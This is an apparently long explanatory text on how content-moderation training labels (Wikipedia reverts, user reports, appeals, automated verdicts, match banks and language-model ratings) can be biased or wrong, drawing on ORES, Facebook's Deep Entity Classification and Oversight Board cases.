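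An older experiment suggests that whose judgement counts as correct can matter more than who labels the training data. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) trained some classifiers on men's toxicity ratings of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and others on women's ratings. Both kinds found 46% or 47% of the comments that men rated toxic, but only 42% or 43% of those that women rated toxic.

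### How the ORES team labelled Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia shows how these problems arise in a working system, because its edits, decisions and models are public. Anyone can edit most pages, and changes appear immediately. English Wikipedia gets about 142,000 edits a day. Volunteers called patrollers look for damaging edits and *revert* them by restoring an earlier version of the page. Each revert is therefore a verdict on an edit, and the site has stored millions of them.

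Halfaker and Geiger (2020) describe the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), which estimates the chance that each edit is damaging. Its developers could take labels from existing traces of past decisions or ask volunteers for new ones, though a new model might need tens of thousands.

The team did use traces when checks showed they were reliable. For a model of article quality on Portuguese Wikipedia, the developers checked how editors had graded articles, found that the editors had applied a clear scale consistently, and trained the model on those grades. Basque Wikipedia had no such grades, so its volunteers had to label articles from scratch.

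Halfaker and Geiger object to the common practice of treating every past revert as a correct judgment of the edit, because many people with different assumptions made those decisions. Patrollers who use machine-learning tools respond within about five seconds of an edit, and most tools show them who made it.

The team built a labelling tool, Wiki Labels, that shows volunteers what changed but hides who changed it. Patrollers might revert both vandalism and a newcomer's honest mistake, but they wanted to respond to the two differently. Volunteers therefore recorded separately whether an edit was damaging and whether the editor meant well, and the team trained a separate model on each answer.

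Hiding the editor's identity did not make ORES neutral. Halfaker and Geiger acknowledge that the labeling tool could not prevent bias against kinds of content. Some labels also came from outside the tool, because the training data included edits by established editors that the team assumed were harmless, according to *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021). That assumption ties the label to the editor's status, so the model could learn to favor established editors.

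Soon after the launch, users reported that ORES was biased against unregistered editors. The developers tested this by rescoring edits after changing only the information about the editor. When they labeled every edit as coming from an unregistered or new editor, their original linear model classified nearly all of them as damaging. A model built from many small decision trees still separated good edits from bad, so much of the bias came from the type of model. Some bias remained. In one example, changing the editor's status to unregistered raised the predicted chance of damage from 6.1% to 8.8%.

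### Comparing reverts with blind judgements

*Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) directly compares reverts with what people would decide without knowing the editor. It studies people who edited English Wikipedia through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. Wikipedia blocks Tor, but 11,363 edits got through between 2007 and 2018.

The researchers compared these edits with others from the same months and measured how often other editors reverted each group's work on articles. Separately, four people judged about 850 edits per group without seeing who had made them. The last figure in the table comes from the researchers' regression coefficients.

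| Editors | Reverted | Judged damaging, identity hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tor users | 41% | 30% |
| Other unregistered editors | 30% | 28% |
| Registered, first edit | 35% | 35% |
| Registered, later edits | 5.5% | about 7% |

For most groups the two columns are close, which is better than the ORES team's worries might suggest. Equal totals can still hide mistakes in both directions, because the edits that were reverted may not be the ones that were damaging. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% of a trial set, so the blind judgements are imperfect too.

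Tor users are the exception, with a gap of 11 percentage points. Some of that gap has little to do with prejudice, because Tor users often undid other people's edits, sometimes in long disputes, and other editors reversed most of those actions. Without them, the revert rate for Tor users falls to 36%, close to the 35% for first edits by registered users. But some reverts were based on who was editing. Of 2,124 reverts of Tor edits that came with a reason, 162 mentioned something like Tor, a proxy or a ban. A model trained on those reverts would learn a rule about who may edit as if it were a judgement of the text.

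### Models trained on reverts

Later researchers returned to reverts to cover many more languages. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict whether someone would revert an edit, using 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022.

The table compares versions of the model on languages that ORES also covers. The middle column shows how many times more often each version flags unregistered editors than registered ones. The last column gives the chance that a version ranks a randomly chosen reverted edit above one that stayed.

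| | Unregistered-to-registered ratio | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual reverts | 7.9 | |
| ORES | 20.0 | 0.84 |
| New model, with editor information | 9.5 | 0.88 |
| New model, without editor information | 3.1 | 0.84 |

Trokhymovych and colleagues treat the ratio in actual reverts, 7.9, as the fair target, and by that standard the new model greatly improves on ORES. But the target is fair only if patrollers judge both groups equally well, and the figures from English Wikipedia give some reason to doubt that they do. Editors there reverted ordinary unregistered users 5.5 times as often as registered users past their first edit, but blind judges found damage only about 3.8 times as often. The samples are small and from another period, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

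Whether the editor is registered affects the new model's predictions more than any other input. Adding editor information raises the ranking accuracy from 0.84 to 0.88, while a rule that flags every unregistered editor reaches 0.75. Here too, a test on reverts cannot show whether the added information helps to identify damage or helps to predict whom patrollers will revert.

Some reverts are not evidence of damage. In an "edit war", two sides keep undoing each other's work, so about half of the reverted edits may be attempts to repair the page. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) built a similar model for Wikidata, the database that supplies facts to Wikipedia. They removed edit wars and cases where people had reverted their own edits, which together made up 57.7% of all the edits first labelled "reverted".

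They also asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 Wikidata edits, spread evenly across the range of model scores, and dropped the cases where the editor was unsure, leaving 755. The new model beat ORES on these labels too, so its advantage did not depend entirely on reverts. It still ranked new editors' work less accurately than experienced editors', by 0.096 on the same accuracy scale. The gap was 0.193 for ORES and 0.027 for a version that used only the edit's content.

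### How a flag changes the verdict

Patrollers often see a model's opinion before they decide. RCFilters, a Wikipedia tool, puts coloured dots beside recent edits according to their ORES scores. The dots mark an edit as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured what the dots did to reverts on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. (Halfaker, one of the three, led the development of ORES.)

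Their design relies on the thresholds being arbitrary. Edits that score just above a threshold get a dot, and edits just below it do not. The two groups are almost equally likely to be damaging. The researchers compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold, allowing for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase. Any jump in reverts at a threshold is then the effect of the dot. They counted reverts made within 48 hours by someone other than the edit's author. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia just below and just above each threshold.

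| Flag | All editors | Unregistered | Registered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Maybe damaging" | 6% → 17% | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | 25% → 47% | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 73% → 80% | | |

The flag increased reverts most for registered editors at the two lower thresholds. At the highest threshold, the effect was slightly larger for unregistered editors, but this result is harder to interpret because bots automatically revert edits at that level on some editions.

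Registration is one sign of an established editor. Another is a user page, a profile that committed editors usually create. Among registered editors, the "maybe damaging" flag raised reverts from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a user page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. At the higher thresholds, the researchers found no clear difference. The claim that flags affect established editors most therefore holds when registered editors are compared with unregistered ones, but not when committed editors are compared with newer ones.

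The old model's score therefore changes the labels used to train the new model. Of 1,000 edits just above the "likely damaging" threshold, patrollers revert about 470, but would have reverted only 250 without the flag. The flag thus accounts for nearly half of the "reverted" labels, and for about two-thirds of those on registered editors' edits. A model trained on these reverts would greatly overestimate the difference between edits on either side of the old threshold. The multilingual model's training data may contain this effect, because ORES was still in use when patrollers made those reverts.

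The jump has two possible explanations. Patrollers may defer to the flag and revert edits they would otherwise have accepted, which raises the false-positive rate *a*. Or the flag may direct their attention to damage they would have missed, in which case more edits get examined and the label "not reverted" becomes more trustworthy.

The pattern for registered editors favours the attention explanation. Patrollers reverted their unflagged edits about half as often as unflagged edits by unregistered editors with the same "likely damaging" score, but reverted flagged edits from both groups at similar rates. ORES overestimates damage by unregistered editors, so at equal scores the registered editors' edits should, if anything, have been worse. Patrollers had apparently been overlooking some of them when they weren't flagged. However, deference could also make the rates similar if patrollers followed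 the flag regardless of who the editor was.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore checked how often a third person undid the revert, since this suggests the revert was a mistake. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that someone undid fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold, and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". They found no clear change for these editors at the lowest threshold, or for registered editors without a user page at any threshold.

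At the "likely damaging" threshold, the flag reduced the share of reverts that third parties undid, but the figures imply that the number rose from about 10 to 14 per 1,000 edits by unregistered editors, because the flag led to so many more reverts. The researchers read the result as a lower false-positive rate, but that rate is the share of harmless edits that get reverted, and it may have risen. The flag added 167 reverts per 1,000 edits, but only about four more were undone. That is 2.3% of the added reverts, a smaller share than among the reverts that would have happened anyway. Widespread blind obedience to the flag should have produced more disputes.

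This evidence favours better attention as the explanation, but undone reverts are a weak measure of error. A bad revert is undone only if someone notices it and cares enough to reverse it, and no one may be watching an unregistered newcomer's edits. RCFilters also shows its dots on the lists editors use to follow pages, so anyone who might have undone the revert may have seen the same flag and deferred to it too. A stronger test would have people judge edits from both sides of a threshold without seeing the flag or who made the edit. If they found the added reverts as well founded as the rest, attention would be the better explanation.

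## User reports and appeals as labels

A platform's users also produce labels when they report posts and accounts they object to, or appeal penalties they think are wrong. A report usually sends the item to a reviewer, whose decision becomes the label. A platform can also treat the report itself as an approximate label, as Facebook has done for abusive accounts. AI companies collect a similar signal when users rate a chatbot's replies.

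User reports are attractive as labels because they don't depend on the current model's score, so they can reveal violations that the model missed. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) write in *Friend or Faux* that Facebook disabled more than 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, 99.8% of them before any user reported them. The remaining 0.2% is about 4.4 million accounts. The software caught most fakes within minutes of their creation, but these lasted long enough for someone to report them. A model trained only on accounts the software caught would have few examples like these.

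### A report depends on who saw the item

Suppose 1% of the people who see a post stop to judge it. Those who do so report 90% of violations and 10% of harmless posts. Each view then produces a report with probability *q*, which is 0.9% for a violation and 0.1% for a harmless post. If *n* people see the post, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

A harmless post that 5,000 people see is more likely to draw a report (a 99% chance) than a violation that 50 people see (36%).

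A single report is also weaker evidence of a violation when more people have seen the post. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) treats each viewer's decision not to report a story as weak evidence that the story is genuine. The table applies the paper's model to the figures above, for a kind of post that breaks the rules 20% of the time.

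| People who saw the post | Chance that it is a violation, given exactly one report |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 69% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |

The calculation assumes that viewers judge independently and resemble one another. In a closed group whose members enjoy racist jokes, the silence of 999 viewers proves very little, and the one person who complained may well be right.

People also report for reasons unrelated to the rules. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) lists social or political objections to a post, joint efforts to get a post punished, and personal vendettas. Participants in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of users who flag content, lost motivation to flag when platforms responded poorly to their earlier flags. Some also hesitated to flag an account because its owner could lose it, but saw flagging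 a single post as less serious.

A model that learns to predict user reports learns about audiences and their motives as well as violations. If a platform ignores complaints about some kind of abuse, users may stop sending them, and the fall in reports will look like a fall in abuse.

### How often reports are right

*The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that reported content on the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers was very likely to break the rules. The site let users file unlimited reports and did not penalise false ones. The study counted a report as valid if the site's human inspectors removed the content, so a report based on a prejudice that users and inspectors shared would have counted as valid. At Meta, by contrast, reviewers found too much plainly harmless content among user reports.

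Fake accounts are harder to judge than rude answers, because a convincing profile may show no sign of who runs it. *You Can't Just Turn the Crank* (Freeman, 2018), a talk on using machine learning against online abuse, puts getting good labelled data first among its practical questions. Freeman had previously led anti-abuse teams at LinkedIn. *Can You Spot the Fakes?* (2017), an earlier study by Freeman, used LinkedIn data to test how far user feedback could help detect fake accounts. According to a summary by Tschiatschek and colleagues, only a small number of users could detect them with good accuracy that persisted over time.

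A user can build a record of accurate reports by luck. If 100,000 users each report five accounts, and each report has a 50% chance of being right, about 3,125 users will be right all five times, but only about half of their next five reports will be right. A platform therefore has to select trusted reporters on one set of reports and test whether their accuracy persists on a later set. Most users may not report often enough for that. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite studies of phishing and web security in which a few people did much of the reporting.

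Mistakes about fake accounts can also affect some people more than others. Kohno, Redmiles and Wang (2024) studied how 695 people judged whether LinkedIn profiles were artificial. Participants' judgments varied with the identity shown in the profile, whether they shared that identity, and which parts of the profile they saw. If people who file reports have the same biases, some real users will attract more false reports than others, and a model trained on those reports will learn the same bias.

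### Weighting reporters by their record

The simplest way to combine reports is to count them. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) compared counting with a weighted rule in an experiment with automated accounts that adapt to avoid detection. The weighted rule gave more influence to participants with a higher F1-score, which combines precision and recall. Counting was most precise, at 66.6%, when it required three reports. Requiring more lowered precision because some real accounts were reported often. The weighted rule was right about all 12 accounts on which the two rules disagreed.

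Those figures imply only about 164 accounts, so the gain could be smaller or larger elsewhere. Calculating an F1-score also requires knowing which accounts are fake, so experts have to check reports before the platform can learn which users' reports need less checking.

Tschiatschek and colleagues study which reports to check. Their algorithm, Detective, estimates how often each user flags fake stories and how often each user leaves genuine ones alone. It sends a few stories to an expert each day and updates these estimates from the answers.

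Always acting on the current best estimate can fail. Suppose one user is known to be slightly better than chance, while another is known to be either always right or always wrong. The algorithm may follow the first user forever and never test the second, who would be far more useful. Detective avoids this by drawing each user's accuracy at random from the values that still seem plausible, and acting as if the draw were true. A user whose accuracy is uncertain sometimes gets a high draw, so the expert checks a story that the user flagged, and the result improves the estimate of that user's accuracy.

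Breuer and colleagues use behaviour that people don't intend as a report. Their algorithm, SybilEdge, uses whom a new Facebook account sends friend requests to, and whether those people accept. Suppose someone accepts 80% of requests from real users and 10% of requests from fakes. If 5% of new accounts are fake, a refusal from this person raises the chance that the sender is fake to 19%, and an acceptance lowers it to 0.7%. SybilEdge combines many such signals and gives more weight to those it can estimate confidently. Among accounts that had sent only a few requests, it rated a random fake account as more likely to be fake than a random real one over 90% of the time.

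Over a third of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept friend requests from one kind of sender, real or fake, as from the other. This is compatible with Freeman's finding that few users are skilled at identifying fake accounts, because a person can respond a little differently to fake accounts without reliably recognizing them. An algorithm can add up many of these small differences. Someone answering a friend request also has less reason to lie than someone trying to get an enemy banned.

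### Coordinated false reports

A group that wants an acceptable post removed can try to get it reviewed many times. In Facebook's review system, reports of the same post at different times can create separate review jobs. If reviewers wrongly mark such a post as a violation 2% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, 50 reviews have a 64% chance of producing at least one wrong verdict. If the error rate for that kind of post is 10%, ten reviews have a 65% chance. A platform can prevent this by applying its first verdict to all later reports of the same post, but then a mistaken first verdict stands.

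Automatic penalties make an attack easier because the attacker doesn't have to fool a reviewer. Facebook once disabled apps automatically when negative feedback about them crossed a threshold. Vernal (2011) explains in *Using Feedback to Shape Distribution* that a change to the system gave too much weight to some types of feedback, and it wrongly disabled apps, which Facebook quickly restored. Nobody had attacked the system, but attackers could exploit the same kind of rule by submitting negative feedback themselves.

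False removals do the most damage to training when they concentrate on one subject. Suppose a platform's training set has 500 harmless posts with a protest slogan, and a campaign of false reports gets 300 of them removed. A classifier that recognises the slogan will give similar posts a score of about 0.6. It may flag them even after the campaign ends, and those new flags will have no suspicious reports attached. The false removals also look like ordinary ones in the platform's records, which makes such attacks hard to count.

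One defence is to give each reporter a reputation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which studies AI agents that report one another, starts with the score

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of the agent's reports that a check confirmed and *f* is the number that it rejected. A new reporter starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check.

An attacker can defeat this by mixing true reports with false ones. Someone who files two true reports for every false one keeps a score of 2/3. On a social network, that person could report obvious spam to raise their score, then falsely report a political opponent. If each false report counts three times as much, the attacker needs six true reports for each false one to keep that score. But the score of anyone who keeps to a fixed mix still settles at a fixed level, so it stops separating heavy abusers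 from lighter ones. The researchers therefore penalize each further false report more than the last, so the score of anyone who mixes true and false reports keeps falling.

That rule also punishes honest people who make occasional mistakes. Worse, a report counts as "false" whenever the check rejects it, and the check may be wrong. If someone correctly reports ten insults in a language that reviewers know poorly, and the reviewers reject four of the reports, the basic formula lowers the person's reputation to 0.62, and the version with triple penalties lowers it to 0.38. A system that ignores reporters below 2/3 would then skip this person's next report, and the training data would lose one of its few sources of examples in that language.

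Detective did well in simulations even when most users were hostile. But the simulated spammers gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, whatever the story, so the algorithm could learn to treat their reports as evidence of the opposite. Real attackers can report honestly on everything except their target, and a long record of accurate reports would then lead the algorithm to give their false ones more weight.

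### Which mistakes appeals correct

Appeals challenge a moderation decision that has already been made. They usually come from users whose posts were removed, who have lost the post and normally know about the removal.

| Verdict | True status | Who might contest it | Likely effect on the stored label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Harmless | The author | Corrected if the author appeals and wins |
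| Removed | Violation | The author | Stays correct if the appeal fails |
| Left up | Violation | A reporter or victim, if there is one | Usually stays wrong |
| Left up | Harmless | Perhaps an unhappy reporter | Usually stays correct |

On the invented platform with a million posts, suppose the software removes all 1,000 flagged posts, including the 90 harmless ones. If appeals reverse 54 of those 90 removals, 36 wrong "violation" labels remain. Correcting the labels raises the precision of the removals from 91% to 96% but doesn't change recall, because the 1,090 violations that nobody flagged stay up.

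The corrections also depend on who appeals. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 90 posts in each of two languages. In the first language, 60% of the authors appeal, but in the second only 20% do, perhaps because the appeal form is badly translated. If every appeal succeeds, 36 wrong labels remain in the first language and 72 in the second. A model trained on the corrected data would therefore learn from twice as many wrong labels in the second language.

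### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. The table shows three versions of the invented platform, each with 90 mistakes among 1,000 removals. All three decide every appeal correctly and differ only in how hard it is to appeal.

| How authors appeal | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | Overturn rate | Wrong labels left |
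|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One click | 81 | 729 | 10% | 9 |
| Short form | 54 | 126 | 30% | 36 |
| Long form with documents | 27 | 9 | 75% | 63 |

The error rate is 9% in every row. The long form has the highest overturn rate because only people with a strong case bother to fill it in, but it also leaves the most mistakes in the training data. A platform could therefore lower its overturn rate just by making appeals easier, without improving its first decisions.

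If appeals are decided correctly, the number of mistakes is at least the number of reversals and at most the reversals plus the decisions that nobody appealed. For the platform with the short form, that is between 54 and 874 mistakes, or 5.4% to 87.4% of removals. Only checking some of the removals that nobody appealed would narrow the range.

The same caution applies to the official EU figures. The European Commission reports a 30% reversal rate under the Digital Services Act, which amounts to about 50 million changed decisions. Facebook's reported precision implies an error rate of roughly 9%. The two rates cover different services and decisions, so they can't be compared directly, but the short-form example shows that the same system could have both.

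A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was based on a misreading of the rule. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, draws on New York Times reporting about Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. Meta deleted Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, Meta was right about the posts and wrong only about the account owner. A training set that labelled the posts harmless after the account was restored would contain a serious error.

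Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. Escalated cases like this may get a careful decision, which makes the label more reliable, but they come from users who are unusually persistent or can reach journalists. Even a careful decision may not be final. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it again, so the account's label would depend on the day Meta copied its data.

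### Appeals decided by AI

In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. The company later laid off thousands of people, including some who did this work. Constantin describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the business's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later an automated system rejected the appeal with the message "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

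Meta disputes that AI does this work worse than people. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that the new tools find 10% more violations than human reviewers do, with 13% fewer mistakes. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five of the accounts that the Times asked about. If so, the new tools didn't cause those bans, but that doesn't explain why Hanson's appeal failed. The 13% figure also doesn't measure how often an AI system corrects a mistake on appeal. A model can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still repeat nearly all of its own mistakes when it reviews the same cases again.

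An appeal is useful for training when it adds a second judgement that can differ from the first for good reasons. Suppose all 1,000 authors on the invented platform appeal. An independent reviewer who recognises 80% of the 90 wrong removals, and never restores a real violation, corrects 72. About 2% of the 928 upheld removals are then wrong. If the original model decides the appeals from the same information and gives the same answers, it upholds all 1,000 removals, and 9% are still wrong. The records would nevertheless show that every removal had survived an appeal. Giving these labels extra weight would make the next model more confident in the old model's mistakes.

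Using a different model to review appeals helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Two models trained on the same verdicts may misread the same dialect or slogan. A language model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some appeals may succeed by chance, and those reversals add noise to the labels.

An automated appeal can still add information. The system might consider evidence that the first model didn't have, such as a login record showing that hackers controlled the account, or the author's explanation of a joke. It could also apply the rule more consistently than a tired reviewer. A platform could test this by giving a random sample of its appeals to experienced reviewers without showing them either automated decision. If the reviewers restore many accounts that the AI did not, an upheld appeal is a poor reason to trust a label.

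## Training on automated verdicts

When software removes a post or disables an account and nobody checks the decision, the platform can still store it as a training label. These labels are plentiful and easy to collect, but a model trained on them also learns the software's mistakes. Facebook's detector for abusive accounts is the best documented example, because its engineers published where the labels came from, how often they were wrong, and how well the model worked with and without human labels.

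### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that scores active Facebook accounts for abuse. It is meant to catch accounts that get past earlier defences, including fake profiles, hijacked accounts and accounts that spread spam or scams. An attacker can make one profile look ordinary but has much less control over how its friends behave. The model therefore uses more than 20,000 "deep features", which summarise the people, groups and devices connected to an account, such as the average age of the account's friends.

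A model with so many inputs needs millions of examples. Human labels are expensive because a reviewer considers hundreds of signals about each account, so the engineers combined a small number of human labels with a much larger number of approximate ones.

| Label | Who or what decided | Accounts |
|---|---|---:|
| Fake | Reports, rules and earlier detectors | 30 million |
| Compromised | Reports, rules and earlier detectors | 780,000 |
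| Spam | Reports, rules and earlier detectors | 620,000 |
| Scam | Reports, rules and earlier detectors | 620,000 |
| Presumed harmless | Nobody | 260 million |
| Abusive | Human reviewers | 120,000 |
| Harmless | Human reviewers | 120,000 |

More than half of the approximate abuse labels came from automatic rules, such as one that caught people who sent friend requests too quickly. About 10% of the labels came from "signatures" that Facebook identified after noticing a wave of scripted attacks. The presumed harmless accounts were a random sample of active accounts with no abuse label. The human labels also came from randomly sampled accounts.

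Reviewers checked a random sample of the approximate labels and found that 90% to 95% were right. If that rate holds for all 32 million abuse labels, between 1.6 and 3.2 million of them were wrong, which is at least six times the number of human labels.

The harmless labels may contain even more mistakes. During the evaluation, about 3.8% of Facebook accounts were abusive. At that rate, nearly 10 million of the 260 million accounts presumed harmless would have been abusive, and these are the accounts the model was supposed to find.

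### The two training stages

In the first stage, a neural network learns to predict the approximate labels from the deep features. It has hidden layers of 512, 64 and 32 units. After training, the engineers ignore its predictions and keep the 32 numbers that the last hidden layer computes for each account.

In the second stage, seven small decision trees learn from the human labels which combinations of those 32 numbers indicate abuse. The trees produce the final score.

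This limits the damage from wrong approximate labels. Suppose a rule wrongly flags wedding photographers because they send friend requests to dozens of guests after each event. The network may output a distinctive combination of numbers for photographers, and the trees can then learn from the human labels that this combination is usually harmless.

The second stage can only use distinctions that are preserved in the 32 numbers. If reports, rules and earlier detectors all miss some kind of abuse, the first stage isn't trained to separate it from ordinary behaviour, and the human labels in the second stage may not be able to correct this.

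### How much the human labels added

Xu and colleagues tested three models on 60,000 human-labelled accounts, half of them abusive. All the accounts had already passed Facebook's checks at registration and login, so the easiest cases were gone. Ranking accuracy is how often a model rates a random abusive account as more likely to be abusive than a random harmless one.

| Model | Training labels | Ranking accuracy | Recall at 95% precision |
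|---|---|---:|---:|
| Account behaviour only | Human | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Deep features, one stage | Approximate | 0.89 | 22% |
| Deep features, two stages | Approximate, then human | 0.90 | 50% |

The second stage more than doubled recall but barely changed ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracy depends on the whole range of scores, while a platform that disables accounts automatically acts only on accounts with the highest scores. A few harmless accounts with very high scores can rule out a threshold that would catch many abusive ones.

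The human labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the two-stage model also adds decision trees to the one-stage model's neural network. The human labels were also more accurate than the approximate ones, and they came from a random sample that included accounts the rules had missed. Training the same trees on 240,000 approximate labels would show how much the trees contributed. Training them on human verdicts about accounts the rules had caught would show how much the random sampling mattered.

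Human labels alone were not enough either. The behavioural model was trained on them and performed worst, though this may be partly because it had only about 100 features.

The model's recall in use would probably be lower than the reported 50%. If the researchers calculated precision directly on their test set, where half the accounts were abusive, the threshold that gave 95% precision also flagged about 2.6% of harmless accounts. On Facebook, about 5% of the accounts that other systems left in place were abusive, so only around half of the flags at that threshold would be correct. Precision in production stayed at or above 97% during a month of checks, so Facebook must have used a stricter threshold, which would catch fewer abusive accounts.

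### Why the engineers dropped "posted a URL"

One experimental spam model used a feature that recorded whether an account had posted a link. Spammers post links far more often than other people, so this feature came to dominate the model, which then flagged almost everyone who had posted a link.

Xu and colleagues blame bias in the training data. The approximate labels make this kind of mistake easy. One of Facebook's rules catches accounts that share links to known phishing sites, so every account it labels has posted a link. A model can therefore reproduce the rule's labels quite well by flagging accounts that post links, without learning which links are dangerous.

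The engineers responded by removing every feature that described only the account. This also made evasion harder, since a spammer who learns that links look suspicious can put the web address in a photo instead.

The engineers removed the account owner's age, gender and country, among other features. If attackers usually give their fake accounts a young age, a model trained on age may become more likely to classify young people's accounts as fake. But friends are often of similar ages and live in the same country, so the friends' average age or most common country can reveal much of what the engineers removed. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the model's performance for any group, but acknowledge that retraining could produce one. Facebook monitors certain groups for sudden increases in false positives and adjusts the model when it finds one.

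### The daily random sample and the holdouts

Every day, Facebook's reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts, regardless of how the Deep Entity Classification model had scored them. Over a month, an average of 3.8% were abusive. Adding back the accounts that only the model had caught raises the figure to 5.2%. The model had therefore removed about 27% of the abusive accounts that other systems missed, well below its 50% recall in the offline test.

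The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 accounts drawn from all of Facebook, including accounts that other systems had already caught. Recall on this sample was 98% at 95% precision. Most abusive accounts are easy to detect, so high overall recall can hide poor recall on the difficult ones.

A random sample of 20,000 accounts is enough to measure a rate of 3.8% in a single day to within about 0.3 percentage points, apart from any mistakes the reviewers make. Because the accounts are chosen at random, the measurement doesn't depend on how the model classifies them. Labelling took enough reviewer time to limit other research. Other teams at Facebook also needed these labels, and the engineers had no spare reviewers to test whether labelling the accounts with the most uncertain classifications would improve the model faster.

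For some kinds of abuse, Facebook also kept a *holdout*, a random sample of accounts that the model had classified as abusive but that Facebook did not block until engineers had confirmed the abuse. Blocking the accounts immediately would have prevented the abuse, so the engineers could not have learned whether the model's prediction was right. Facebook doesn't use holdouts for every kind of abuse because the delay exposes some people to abuse that it could have prevented. A holdout also measures only precision, because it contains no accounts that the model missed.

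### One verdict applied to every copy

Some automation involves no prediction. Once reviewers have judged an image, Meta converts it into a *hash*, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a "Media Matching Service bank". The bank then applies the first verdict to every later copy by deleting it, covering it with a warning or leaving it alone, depending on how Meta has configured the bank.

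The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case in which that first verdict was wrong. (The Board is an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta.) In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that parodied the national police crest and showed officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer later mistakenly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 Meta automatically removed the user's post, which had received three views and no user reports.

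The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, this time under its rule against inciting violence. Other people appealed 215 removals of the same cartoon, and reviewers reversed 210 of them. Those reversals restored individual posts but left the image in the bank, so the system could keep removing new copies. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the image was still in the bank. Meta took it out only after the Board took up the case.

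Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. If each reviewer independently misjudged 5% of images, both would be wrong about only one in 400. But an image that misleads one person often misleads another. If 60% of reviewers would misread a particular cartoon, two randomly chosen reviewers will wrongly agree about it 36% of the time.

Match banks can also distort a training set. Suppose a bank wrongly removes 10,000 copies of a cartoon about the police, and 210 of the users who posted it win their appeals. If the platform stores each removal as a label, 9,790 wrong labels remain, all from one mistake. A classifier that learns from them may flag other cartoons about the police, which a match bank would not do. Counting each distinct image once would greatly reduce the effect. The actual number of removals in the Colombian case is not public because Meta barred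 the Oversight Board from disclosing it.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022) describes several safeguards. Some teams send images with many appeals for another review within 48 hours. Others use an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on an image after a small number of successful appeals. Reviewers can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies. These safeguards depend largely on appeals, so they offer little protection for an image that only a few people post. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks under each policy, arguing that the figures would give an incomplete picture of its accuracy.

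### Language models as labellers

A match bank repeats a verdict on copies of one image, but a large language model can apply a written rule to millions of different posts. If the model misinterprets the rule, the error can affect all of them.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, October 2026) compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news-site comments from Civil Comments, a public archive in which most comments have ratings from four or more people. The study counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, which was true of 7.6%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the raters and flagged 22%. Even if it caught every toxic comment, about two-thirds of its flags were on comments that most of their raters did not consider toxic.

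Many of these false positives came from the word "you". The table gives the share of non-toxic comments that Haiku and a single human rater flagged. (The study judged the single rater against the majority of the comment's other raters.)

| | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single human rater | 6% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |

All seven language models in the study flagged too many comments that addressed someone directly. Haiku, for example, labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same comment with "they" in place of "you". It also flagged too many such comments on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, though not in conversations with chatbots.

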